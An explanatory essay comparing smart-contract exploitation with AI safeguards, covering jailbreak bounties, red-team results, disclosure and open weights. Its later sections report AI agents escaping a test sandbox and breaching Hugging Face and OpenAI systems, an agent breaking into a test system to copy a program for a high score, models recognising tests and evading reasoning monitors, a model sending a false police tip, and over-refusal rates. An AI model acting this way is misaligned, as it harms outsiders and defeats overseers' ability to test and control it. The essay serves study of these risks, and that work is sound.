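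The repair scores matter most for defenders. CyberChainBench counted a repair only if it stopped the original attack and still let past legitimate transactions through. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks but passed the full test only 1.1% of the time, because its repairs also blocked ordinary users. *BountyBench* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that several agents were much better at repairing flaws in ordinary software than at exploiting them, with repair scores of around 90%. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from smart contracts themselves and how much from CyberChainBench's stricter test. Even a good repair often cannot be applied, because only 153 of the 541 incidents involved contracts whose developers had built in a way to replace the code.

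### How much searching a thief can afford

Thieves and honest searchers can use the same AI at the same price, but a thief keeps the whole loot. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, worked out what this means for a system they built called A1, which gives a language model tools for studying contracts and testing exploits on a copy of the blockchain. With six different models, A1 reproduced 26 of 36 past thefts. The best model succeeded in 54% of its runs, at about $3.59 each. They estimate the profit from scanning one contract as

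expected profit = ρ × P × S × R − C

Here ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, P is the chance of finishing before a thief strikes, S is the agent's success rate, R is the payment for a success, and C is the cost of a scan. If one contract in 1,000 is flawed, a thief breaks even when the flaw is worth $6,000, but a defender breaks even only at $60,000. A bounty of 10% of the money at risk would produce this tenfold gap.

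Round numbers give the same thresholds. Suppose that one contract in 1,000 is flawed, a scan costs $3, and an agent succeeds in time on half of the flawed contracts. A searcher then has to scan an average of 2,000 contracts for each success, at a cost of $6,000.

| | Thief | Bounty hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each success | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Share of the money received | 100% | 10% |
| Value at which searching breaks even | $6,000 | $60,000 |
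| Most they can spend per contract if a flaw is worth $60,000 | $30 | $3 |

When a contract holds between $6,000 and $60,000, only thieves have a financial reason to search it for flaws. If scans become ten times cheaper, that range drops to between $600 and $6,000. Bounty hunters would then have reason to check a contract holding $10,000, which helps defend contracts whose flaws are easy to find. But for flaws that take far more searching to find, a thief can still afford ten times as much searching as a bounty hunter.

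The gap is smaller if the thief might not keep the money. With a 30% chance of keeping it, the thief's threshold rises to $20,000. But many small contracts offer no bounty, so the honest searcher earns nothing from finding bugs in them.

A protocol's developers are in a much better position than a bounty hunter. If they value their users' deposits as much as a thief does, a scan is worth the same to both. For a protocol with $1 million in deposits, the $3 scan above would prevent an expected loss of $500. The developers can also run the scan before launch, when there is nothing to steal. The comparison is therefore most worrying for contracts that nobody maintains.

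Defenders also have to start early. Gervais and Zhou compared A1's running times with how long past flaws had existed before thieves used them. In their simulations, an immediate scan finished before the theft in 86% to 89% of cases. They give 6% to 21% for a scan that starts a week late, but those figures also count cases where A1 finds no exploit. Excluding those cases raises the figure for a late scan to about 39%.

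### AI in actual thefts

A blockchain records what a thief's transactions did but not how the thief found the flaw, so the evidence for AI's part in real thefts is mostly indirect. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* cites monthly counts from the security firm PeckShield. Hacks rose from 16 in January 2026 to about 40 in each of April, May and June, and to a record 50 in August, though losses in August were about half of July's. Cheap searching for flaws would produce this pattern of more thefts of smaller sums.

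Thieves have also been returning to abandoned code. In June they twice robbed Aztec Connect, a service its developers had retired, exploiting a different flaw each time and taking about $2.2 million in each theft. This fits Beosin's account of thieves scanning old contracts in bulk.

But the counts could have risen for other reasons. Security firms may be using AI to notice small thefts they would once have missed, and attackers can copy an earlier theft without AI. zkSecurity also sells AI-assisted audits. AI may have helped attackers with deception or research in the year's largest thefts, at Drift, KelpDAO and Binance, but the public accounts don't establish how much. AI companies' usage records or a thief's seized computer would be far better evidence than a monthly total.

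zkSecurity considers most three-year-old audits "almost worthless", even where the code has not changed. That goes too far, because any flaws the auditors found and the developers fixed are still gone. It is a fairer description of what an old audit reveals about the flaws that remain.

### Is all of DeFi unsafe?

In May 2026 Manuel Aráoz, who co-founded OpenZeppelin and left in 2019, wrote, "I now consider all of DeFi unsafe". He argued that AI agents had become "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities", and that defenders must fix every bug while a thief needs only one. He had been advising friends and family to withdraw even from Aave, MakerDAO and Compound, three of the best-established lending protocols. OpenZeppelin said this was not its position.

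Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer* reported the replies. Hayden Adams, the founder of Uniswap, and Stani Kulechov, the founder of Aave, pointed out that defenders can use the same AI tools and could make protocols more secure over time. Marc Zeller, who founded a group that works on Aave's governance, said less than 10% of the past year's problems in DeFi came from code. Aráoz answered that he had also meant settings, economic design and how teams protect their keys, and that agents were superhuman at finding weaknesses in those too.

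Zeller's figure is hard to reconcile with the losses. Thieves took $128 million from Balancer through a coding flaw that year, compared with $577 million from Drift and KelpDAO together. "Superhuman" is a more accurate description of AI's ability with code, since an AI system came second in the *Shuttle* audit contest. There is much less evidence for it with settings and key protection, which these benchmarks mostly leave out.

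Aráoz argues that an attacker needs only one bug. Anderson made the same point in 2002, and DeFi grew despite it. Aráoz's newer point is that searching for bugs has become cheap. In the model, speeding up attackers and defenders equally causes a wave of thefts, and then the rate of theft returns to its old level. Aráoz could therefore be right about the next year or two even if Adams and Kulechov are right about the long run. Their reply applies best to protocols like their own, which have money for scans and developers to fix bugs, and is little help to depositors in an immutable contract whose developers have moved on.

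Withdrawing can be sensible even when a theft is unlikely. Bankless notes that many deposits in lending vaults earn only 2% to 4% a year. If a protocol pays 3% and a safe account pays 2%, the extra 1% makes up for only about a 1% yearly chance of losing everything. Nobody appears to have measured the risk at Aave, MakerDAO or Compound well enough to know whether the extra interest makes up for it.

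### Proofs instead of a record

Formal verification could give depositors a kind of evidence that does not weaken as attackers improve. To prove the piggy bank's rule, that it holds at least as many coins as it owes, its developers have to show two things:

1. The rule holds when the contract launches.
2. If the rule holds before a step, it still holds whenever outside code gets a chance to run, whatever that code does.

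The flawed piggy bank fails the second part. After it sends the first coin, it holds 99 coins but its records still show that it owes 100, and the attacker's code can run at that moment. The repaired version reduces its debt to 99 before it sends anything, so the rule holds throughout. No input can then break the rule, so the attacker loses the advantage of needing only one bug for the harm that the rule covers.

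Such proofs have long been too laborious for most projects. According to Kumar's *AI + Formal Verification*, Vitalik Buterin argued in a May 2026 essay that AI could change this. Developers could use AI to write highly efficient code and prove that it matches a simpler description of what the program should do. Buterin called this the "final form of software development", a term he took from the engineer Yoichi Hirai. Since a computer checks every step of the proof, developers don't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

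They do have to trust the description. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, asks how anyone can know that what a computer has proved corresponds to reality. He recommends starting with programming languages simple enough to describe in a few pages, so that people can check the definitions themselves. The piggy bank's developers might instead have proved that nobody's recorded balance ever rises without a deposit, which is also true of the flawed version, even while the attacker empties it.

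zkSecurity, which also does formal verification, lists other ways to go wrong. A proof may leave out a value that an attacker controls, or developers may connect a proved component incorrectly to code that nobody has proved. A proof about KelpDAO's contracts alone would not have prevented that theft, because the false data came from outside them. Proofs also rest on assumptions about cryptography. Any proof that Tornado Cash pays only its real depositors would have had to assume that nobody can break BN254.

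## What public testing has done for AI safeguards

Researchers have been attacking AI models in public for about as long as thieves have been attacking smart contracts. The longest record is for image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture, and it is discouraging. In a talk from about 2024, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini presented this record as a warning to people who work on the safety of newer systems.

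The attacks began when researchers noticed that they could change a classifier's answer by altering a photograph so slightly that a person saw no difference. In Carlini's example, a leading classifier correctly labelled a picture of a cat with 88% confidence, then labelled the altered picture as guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini admits that no criminal gains anything from this, but it meant that a model could do very well on ordinary pictures and still fail whenever someone deliberately altered the input.

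Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years. Many of these papers proposed defences, and Carlini, a computer security specialist, wrote many papers breaking them. In 2020 the best defences seemed to be improving steadily, at a pace that would have brought accuracy under attack to around 90% within a few years, but progress then levelled off.

### Why so many attacks taught so little

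People proposing defences for image classifiers have often tested them badly, even though good tests are available. Carlini can find out within two days whether such a defence works, because a computer can search for its failures automatically. One defence, presented at a leading security conference, scored 92% on ordinary pictures and apparently did even better under attack, which should have been a warning that the test was faulty. Carlini changed one character in the test, and the score under attack fell to 5%.

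Carlini suspects that researchers made the problem too hard by assuming an attacker who could inspect the whole model and alter any part of the picture. The type of flaw probably mattered too. After a theft from a smart contract, investigators can usually find the faulty lines of code, but a classifier's answer depends on a huge number of values set during training, and no single one of them is the mistake. A successful attack therefore showed that a defence had failed but gave researchers little idea of what to change. In the model of attack and repair, a classifier is a system with an almost unlimited number of flaws, so finding them quickly does not exhaust them.

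Carlini expected language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to be harder to test. A picture of a cat has a correct label, but nobody can write a mathematical rule that separates all the answers that help someone build a bomb from those that don't. Carlini thought nobody in the world could check a defence for a language model in two days. The defence itself might be easier to build, because an attacker has far fewer possible inputs with text than with a picture.

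### A more modest goal

Companies that run language models have some advantages over the academics who defended image classifiers. They can keep a model on their own computers, where attackers cannot inspect it. They can also put filters around it, ban suspicious users and change the defences after an attack.

Developers have also stopped aiming for a perfect defence. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. Universal jailbreaks are more serious. *State of Jailbreaks* (Xander Davies, 2025) describes them as jailbreaks that let a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. The company tries to make them slow and expensive to find. It worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single request, because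 a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges and the attacker would have to keep finding new jailbreaks.

Safeguards were weak at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported British government test results, published in May 2024, for four language models. When the researchers tried basic attacks five times, the models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases.

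### Anthropic's two challenges

Anthropic has run two of the best-documented public tests. Both tested constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The company writes a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, uses Claude to generate many examples of each, and trains the filters on them.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes both tests. In each, participants had to find one jailbreak that produced detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions.

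| | Bounty on the prototype | Public challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Time they spent | Over 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in a week |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

The prototype survived, but it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic then built a version that used less computing power and tested it with 10,000 automatically generated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance, and increased computing use by 23.7%.

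Anthropic opened this version to the public. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid these four participants a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants combined.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in the prototype, but it may have been no stronger than the version that somebody broke. At the rate seen in the public challenge, one universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test would find none about 44% of the time.

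The public challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have updated them as soon as it noticed an attack. On the other hand, Willison was disappointed that the goal of the prototype bounty was a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. His complaint is fair, since a criminal may need only one answer.

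The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Gray Swan on a larger competition that tested AI agents. AISI says the competition found 62,000 vulnerabilities. That number is hard to interpret because there is no agreed way to tell whether two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw. In a smart contract, two attacks exploit the same flaw if they use the same faulty line of code.

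The competition's data are more useful for comparing models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found almost no relationship between how capable models were and how well they resisted attacks, with capability accounting for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The report attributes most of the difference to how much work each company had put into its safeguards.

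### How long experts need

AISI also measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they tested, so the time taken is more informative than whether they succeeded. In the most encouraging comparison, between two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get help with biological weapons rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The specialists broke the earlier system with a publicly known method but had to invent a new one for the later system.

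This improvement was uneven. Davies, who leads AISI's red team (staff who act as attackers), gave times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some companies' recent systems, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Biology may be easier to defend because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions, and it has also had the most attention.

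The results published in 2026 concerned help with cyberattacks, which is harder to block because honest security staff ask similar questions. AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

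OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more heavily before releasing it in July. It used over 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards over more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with everything they found. Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and these jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's hacking ability.

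Unlike a criminal, AISI could read the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that checked for violations, and it could see immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. An outsider would presumably need longer, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. Even so, seven hours of work would cost less than $1,000 at the rate of $5,000 a week assumed earlier for a smart-contract specialist.

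The times are also hard to compare across years, because the systems, the testers' access and the subject all changed. Expert hours may also become a poor measure of how hard a system is to break. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As with smart contracts, a defence that survived because skilled people are expensive can fail when software can search for attacks instead.

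OpenAI reports a further improvement in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, so about a fifth as many got through (OpenAI). The model resisted the attacks in the tests better, but the tests did not measure how long a skilled person would need to find a new attack that works.

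### Repairing a contract and repairing a model

The piggy bank's developers could fix its flaw by swapping two steps, then replay the old attack to check that it fails. They could also prove that no similar attack would succeed, because they can state exactly what the contract must never do.

An AI company has no such line to change. It can train the model on examples of the attack and the refusal it wants, or train a filter to recognise similar requests. Either method changes the odds of refusal across many requests at once. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search at first completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. This retest is equivalent to replaying an old theft. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so that an old weakness does not return unnoticed.

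But a model that refuses one version of a request may answer a slightly different one. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported in GPT-5.6, and AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. Repairs to smart contracts can also miss similar bugs, as happened with Balancer's two rounding errors. Balancer's developers could in principle have listed every place where their code rounded a number, but nobody can list every way to phrase a request.

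Making a model refuse more often can also block legitimate users. In biology, OpenAI measures both kinds of error: answering harmful requests and refusing legitimate ones. It uses difficult test questions and tests the model without its filters. The table combines results from the GPT-5.6 report with those OpenAI published for the GPT-6 models.

| Model | Unsafe answers to the most dangerous questions | Refusals of harmless questions |
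|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless questions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer harmless questions than GPT-5.5 but gave slightly more unsafe answers. Both errors fell a great deal over the whole period, so developers are not simply trading one for the other. Image-classifier researchers did not see such a trend, but these results come from a company's tests of its own models, not from attempts by a determined attacker.

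Even a small rate of needless refusals affects many people, because nearly everyone who uses these models is harmless. Suppose a company receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious. A filter that stops 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.38% of the others will block 95 malicious requests and about 3,800 harmless ones. OpenAI accepted more needless refusals with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users can retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

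AI companies have a large advantage over the developers of an immutable contract because they can change the safeguards on their own computers at any time, and every user gets the new version. This does not help with models that people have already downloaded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

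Jailbreaks are harder to discover than thefts from a smart contract. A blockchain records every theft, but somebody who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot has no reason to tell anyone, so the company has to notice the conversation among millions of others. On a deliberately difficult set of cases, OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. A jailbreak that the monitors miss may stay in use for a long time, which makes reports from friendly outsiders especially valuable.

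### Where outsiders can report a jailbreak

Many AI companies make it hard to report vulnerabilities. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reports. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI, so a researcher who found a jailbreak often could not tell whether the company wanted to hear about it.

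Testing without an invitation is also risky, because someone probing a safeguard to report its weaknesses looks much like someone trying to misuse the model. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that its monitors flag, and it acknowledges that the monitors will sometimes flag valuable defensive work. Verified security researchers can apply for looser limits, but the programme is meant for defensive security work, not attacks on OpenAI's own safeguards.

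A bounty solves this problem for people who follow its rules, because the company has agreed to the attack in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could help keep safeguards up to date. But someone who finds a jailbreak outside a bounty may not have the company's permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find.

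A legal safe harbour would extend this protection to uninvited testers. The company would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and report privately. Like Security Alliance's agreement for white hats, the safe harbour could not rule out criminal charges. It would also need rules about what testers may keep, because someone who gets past a safeguard against weapons advice can end up with that advice.

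Companies also need reports that state how often an attack works, because a jailbreak may work only sometimes, while an exploit of a smart contract normally works every time under the same conditions. If a jailbreak succeeds in a fifth of attempts, an employee who tries it once will probably see a refusal and may dismiss the report. Even after ten tries, there is an 11% chance of seeing only refusals. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore proposes a standard form that includes how often the bad output appears, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates.

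*Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between ordinary software disclosure and AI security, argues that adapting existing procedures is "doomed to fail", partly because it can be unclear who owns a vulnerability. That seems too pessimistic, since AISI and OpenAI have gone through several rounds in which jailbreaks were reported and fixed. But they worked under a private arrangement, with access that few outsiders have.

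A jailbreak for one company's model may also work on another's, and Stanford CRFM hopes that standard reports will make such shared flaws easier to spot. The more companies testers warn about a shared flaw, the more likely it is to leak, which was also a problem for the researchers who found the flaw in the widely copied payment library. Private warnings should be easier to arrange for AI than they were for the library because there are only a few leading AI companies, as long as each one gives researchers somewhere to send them.

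## Which lessons apply to powerful AI

Somebody who jailbreaks an AI model is trying to misuse it, and a company that runs the model on its own computers can keep changing its defences. As models become more powerful, companies also have to decide whether to let people download and alter them, and consider whether a model might do serious harm that nobody asked for. Several people have looked to openly attacked software for guidance on these questions and reached different conclusions.

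### The open-source analogy

Duettmann, who argued that thieves weed out insecure cryptocurrency software, also thinks this hostile setting can help secure AI. The argument is most convincing for the ordinary software around an AI model, such as the programs that limit what the model can access. If thieves have failed for years to break such a program, a misbehaving AI may struggle to break it too. The argument doesn't settle whether exposing the model itself to attack makes it safer.

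Much of that debate concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that they are safer than closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. He compared them to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most web servers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that his case relies on the old idea that if enough people read the code, they will find every bug.

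Meta has kept to this position. In July 2026, Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, signed NVIDIA's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including OpenAI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that a company's business helps predict its view. NVIDIA sells more chips when more people run models, while Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models.

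Hugging Face can also cite its own experience. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that commercial closed models refused to analyse the records of the attack, so Hugging Face used open models on its own computers. The article quotes its chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that AI safety "will be solved in the open". Hugging Face did need models that would analyse the attack, but closed-model companies could meet some of that need by giving security staff looser limits in advance.

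Cryptonewz (2024) quotes Buterin as writing that in cryptography "open source is the only way to make something truly secure", but that opening an AI model makes it much more vulnerable. He was partly concerned about AI that makes decisions inside a blockchain service, for instance as a judge. According to the news site Blockhead, keeping a model closed prevents users from checking how it works, but opening it lets attackers practise on a private copy.

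Suppose that one phrasing in 10,000 fools an AI judge into approving a false claim. An attacker with a copy of the judge can test 10,000 phrasings for $10, at a tenth of a cent each, and submit only the one that works. Without a copy, the attacker has to test them on the live system, which takes about 2,000 accounts if the operator bans each account after five failures.

Thieves rehearse against smart contracts in the same way, on private copies of the blockchain. But a contract's developers can correct each faulty line and may eventually run out of faulty lines, whereas when the AI judge's developers train it to reject the winning phrasing, the attacker goes back to the private copy to look for another. Buterin similarly predicted in September 2025 that if an AI allocates money, people will plant jailbreaks and demands for the money wherever they can, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin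 warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025).

Nobel and colleagues accept that open models get more testers, but doubt that these testers can do as much as Linux's testers can. Elizabeth Seger and co-authors, and Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, have also questioned the comparison with software. Sayash Kapoor and co-authors have asked critics of open models for evidence of added risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. That is a reasonable request, but the answer changes with each generation of models. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the hacking ability of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

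In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release. He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders, and thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers.

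### Misbehaviour that nobody notices

Developers can learn from a failure only if someone discovers it (premise 1). A thief who empties a smart contract leaves a public record and angry depositors, but AI misbehaviour may leave neither. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police about the tip 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip had gone to spam, so the police had little reason to ask who sent it.

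The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious, and OpenAI missed early signs of it too. OpenAI was using sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to measure how well its models could hack. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
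|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, and the agents found new ways out |
| 11 July | Agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
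| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to trace the break-in to its own agents |

The victim therefore announced the attack four days before the company running the attackers knew that it was responsible.

A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Such recognition makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier example, three fruitless searches cut the chance that a contract had a fatal flaw from 50% to 11%. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous tendency, but recognises four tests in five and hides the tendency in those. Each test then reveals the tendency a tenth of the time instead of half, and three clean tests lower the chance only to 42%.

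Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI system can read it as they go. Investigators of thefts rarely get this kind of evidence. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had not switched its monitors on for those tests. That claim may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, since OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitor for its investigation. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors of this kind, so companies cannot rely on written reasoning to reveal misbehaviour.

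### Copies that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot repair their copies (premise 2). The open letter's signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". A criminal has no reason to install a safer version and, according to Nobel and colleagues, can remove the old version's safeguards for less than $200. The model of attack and repair assumes that a flaw disappears when friendly testers find it, but the flaw stays in a criminal's copy however many testers there are.

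Even honest users of open-weight models can fix less than Linux users can. A Linux user who corrects a bug can send the fix to the main project for everyone to use, and one who is dissatisfied with the project can start a rival version from the same source code. Nobel and colleagues explain that companies such as Meta publish the weights but not the training data, so outsiders can adjust a model but cannot rebuild it or reliably trace a fault to its cause. They may have to ask the original developer for a real fix, as they would with a closed model.

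An immutable contract is as hard to repair as an open-weight model, but its depositors can withdraw their funds, as the foundation urged Tornado Cash's users to do. People at risk from an open-weight model often can't protect themselves this way, because a criminal can use the model to attack someone who has never used AI, such as a hospital.

The most persuasive answer is that the rest of the world has time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones, so closed models would give an early warning of any dangerous ability. Six months helps with repairing software, although the Parity alert showed that many people are slow to install a fix. It helps much less against a disease. Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while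 defending against it would take years even in the best case.

A developer can lose the ability to recall even a closed model if somebody steals the weights. Amodei also mentions research, some of it Anthropic's own, on training methods that may make open models safer. If these methods withstand attempts to undo them, the difference between open and closed models would narrow.

### A record that partly restarts

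Developers of a mature contract can stop adding features, and so stop introducing new flaws. AI companies keep releasing new models (premise 3). Suppose that each new model brings six new ways to cause harm, and that friends find two thirds of them first. A company that releases one model a year will have two harmful failures a year, and one that releases two will have four. As in the model of attack and repair, faster testing alone does not change these numbers.

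Training can add flaws to an AI model as well as remove them, whereas a smart contract does not develop new behaviours between audits. OpenAI looked back at one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack on Hugging Face and found that, as the run went on, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Some earned rewards for it. One agent, whose task was to recreate a program, broke into the test system, copied the original and received a high score.

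AI models can also improve faster than the tests used to evaluate them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, whereas an auditor of a lending contract knows roughly what the contract can do.

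But some experience with earlier models carries over to a new one. METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, so experience with earlier models was still a guide. OpenAI replays old jailbreaks against new models, and its models' rate of unsafe answers to dangerous biology questions has fallen a great deal over several generations. Similarly, developers who launch a new version of a protocol use what they learned from the last one, but depositors would be unwise to treat the old version's record as the new one's. How much of an AI model's record carries over probably depends on how much its training and abilities have changed, and nobody has a good way of measuring that.

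### Harm to people who never agreed to it

Depositors in DeFi choose to take a risk, even if few of them can judge it. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) reported that they also broke into four accounts on four other services. In Philadelphia, the police had to explain that their cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Smart contracts can harm outsiders too, as the KelpDAO theft harmed Aave's depositors, but they had at least put money into DeFi.

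A system also has to survive its failures in order to learn from them (premise 4). A DeFi protocol can lose at most everything it holds, and other protocols keep running, but the harm from an engineered pandemic has no such limit.

The Astral Codex Ten post takes this seriously but argues that misuse will grow gradually. Before AI makes terrorists a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, and the first small attack will alarm governments enough to act. On this view, preparing for misuse in advance takes a lot of political capital, and waiting for the first attack is tolerable, even though people would die in it.

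That depends on somebody attempting an attack during the interval. Suppose people attempt such attacks twice a year on average, at random times, and AI takes six months to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of no attempt in those six months is 37%. If the same tools encourage more people to try, and attempts rise to six a year, the chance falls to 5%. The post acknowledges this problem and expects attempts to become more frequent, but bioterrorism has been so rare that there is little evidence either way. A failed attempt also gives no warning about AI unless investigators learn that AI was involved.

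Hacking fits the argument much better. Criminals attempt it constantly, the damage is usually repairable, and the attack on Hugging Face did get a response. OpenAI paused some of its training, and state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents.

### Who learns from a published failure

Lessons from the attack on Hugging Face spread quickly (premise 5). Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis the same day, as Fortune (2026) reported. The attack has received a more thorough post-mortem than most robbed protocols have.

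Attackers can also read these reports. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives this as one reason for withholding some safety information. The other reason is commercial, and it is a bigger obstacle to publishing in AI than in DeFi, where rivals can already read the code. An AI company that explains how it trained a misbehaving model may also reveal how it made the model capable.

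Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that openness still helps on balance. It describes security as a race to detect flaws, check them, coordinate a response and distribute the fix. An open community can spread this work among many people, while a closed company has to do it all. AI also makes it easier to analyse software without the source code, so keeping the code secret gives less protection than it did. This argument is good for ordinary software, including most of what the agents exploited, but weaker for a model's behaviour, because there is no simple fix to distribute.

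Some of the most useful lessons are of little value to an attacker. For example, OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests, and although one team had noticed a problem in May, the people who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. Other companies can check for the same mistakes without learning how to break into anything.

### When the system is also the attacker

Thieves get better tools (premise 6), but a smart contract never looks for its own flaws. OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of looking for theirs. Besides attacking Hugging Face, they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Making such a system more capable improves the product, but it also makes the system a more capable potential attacker.

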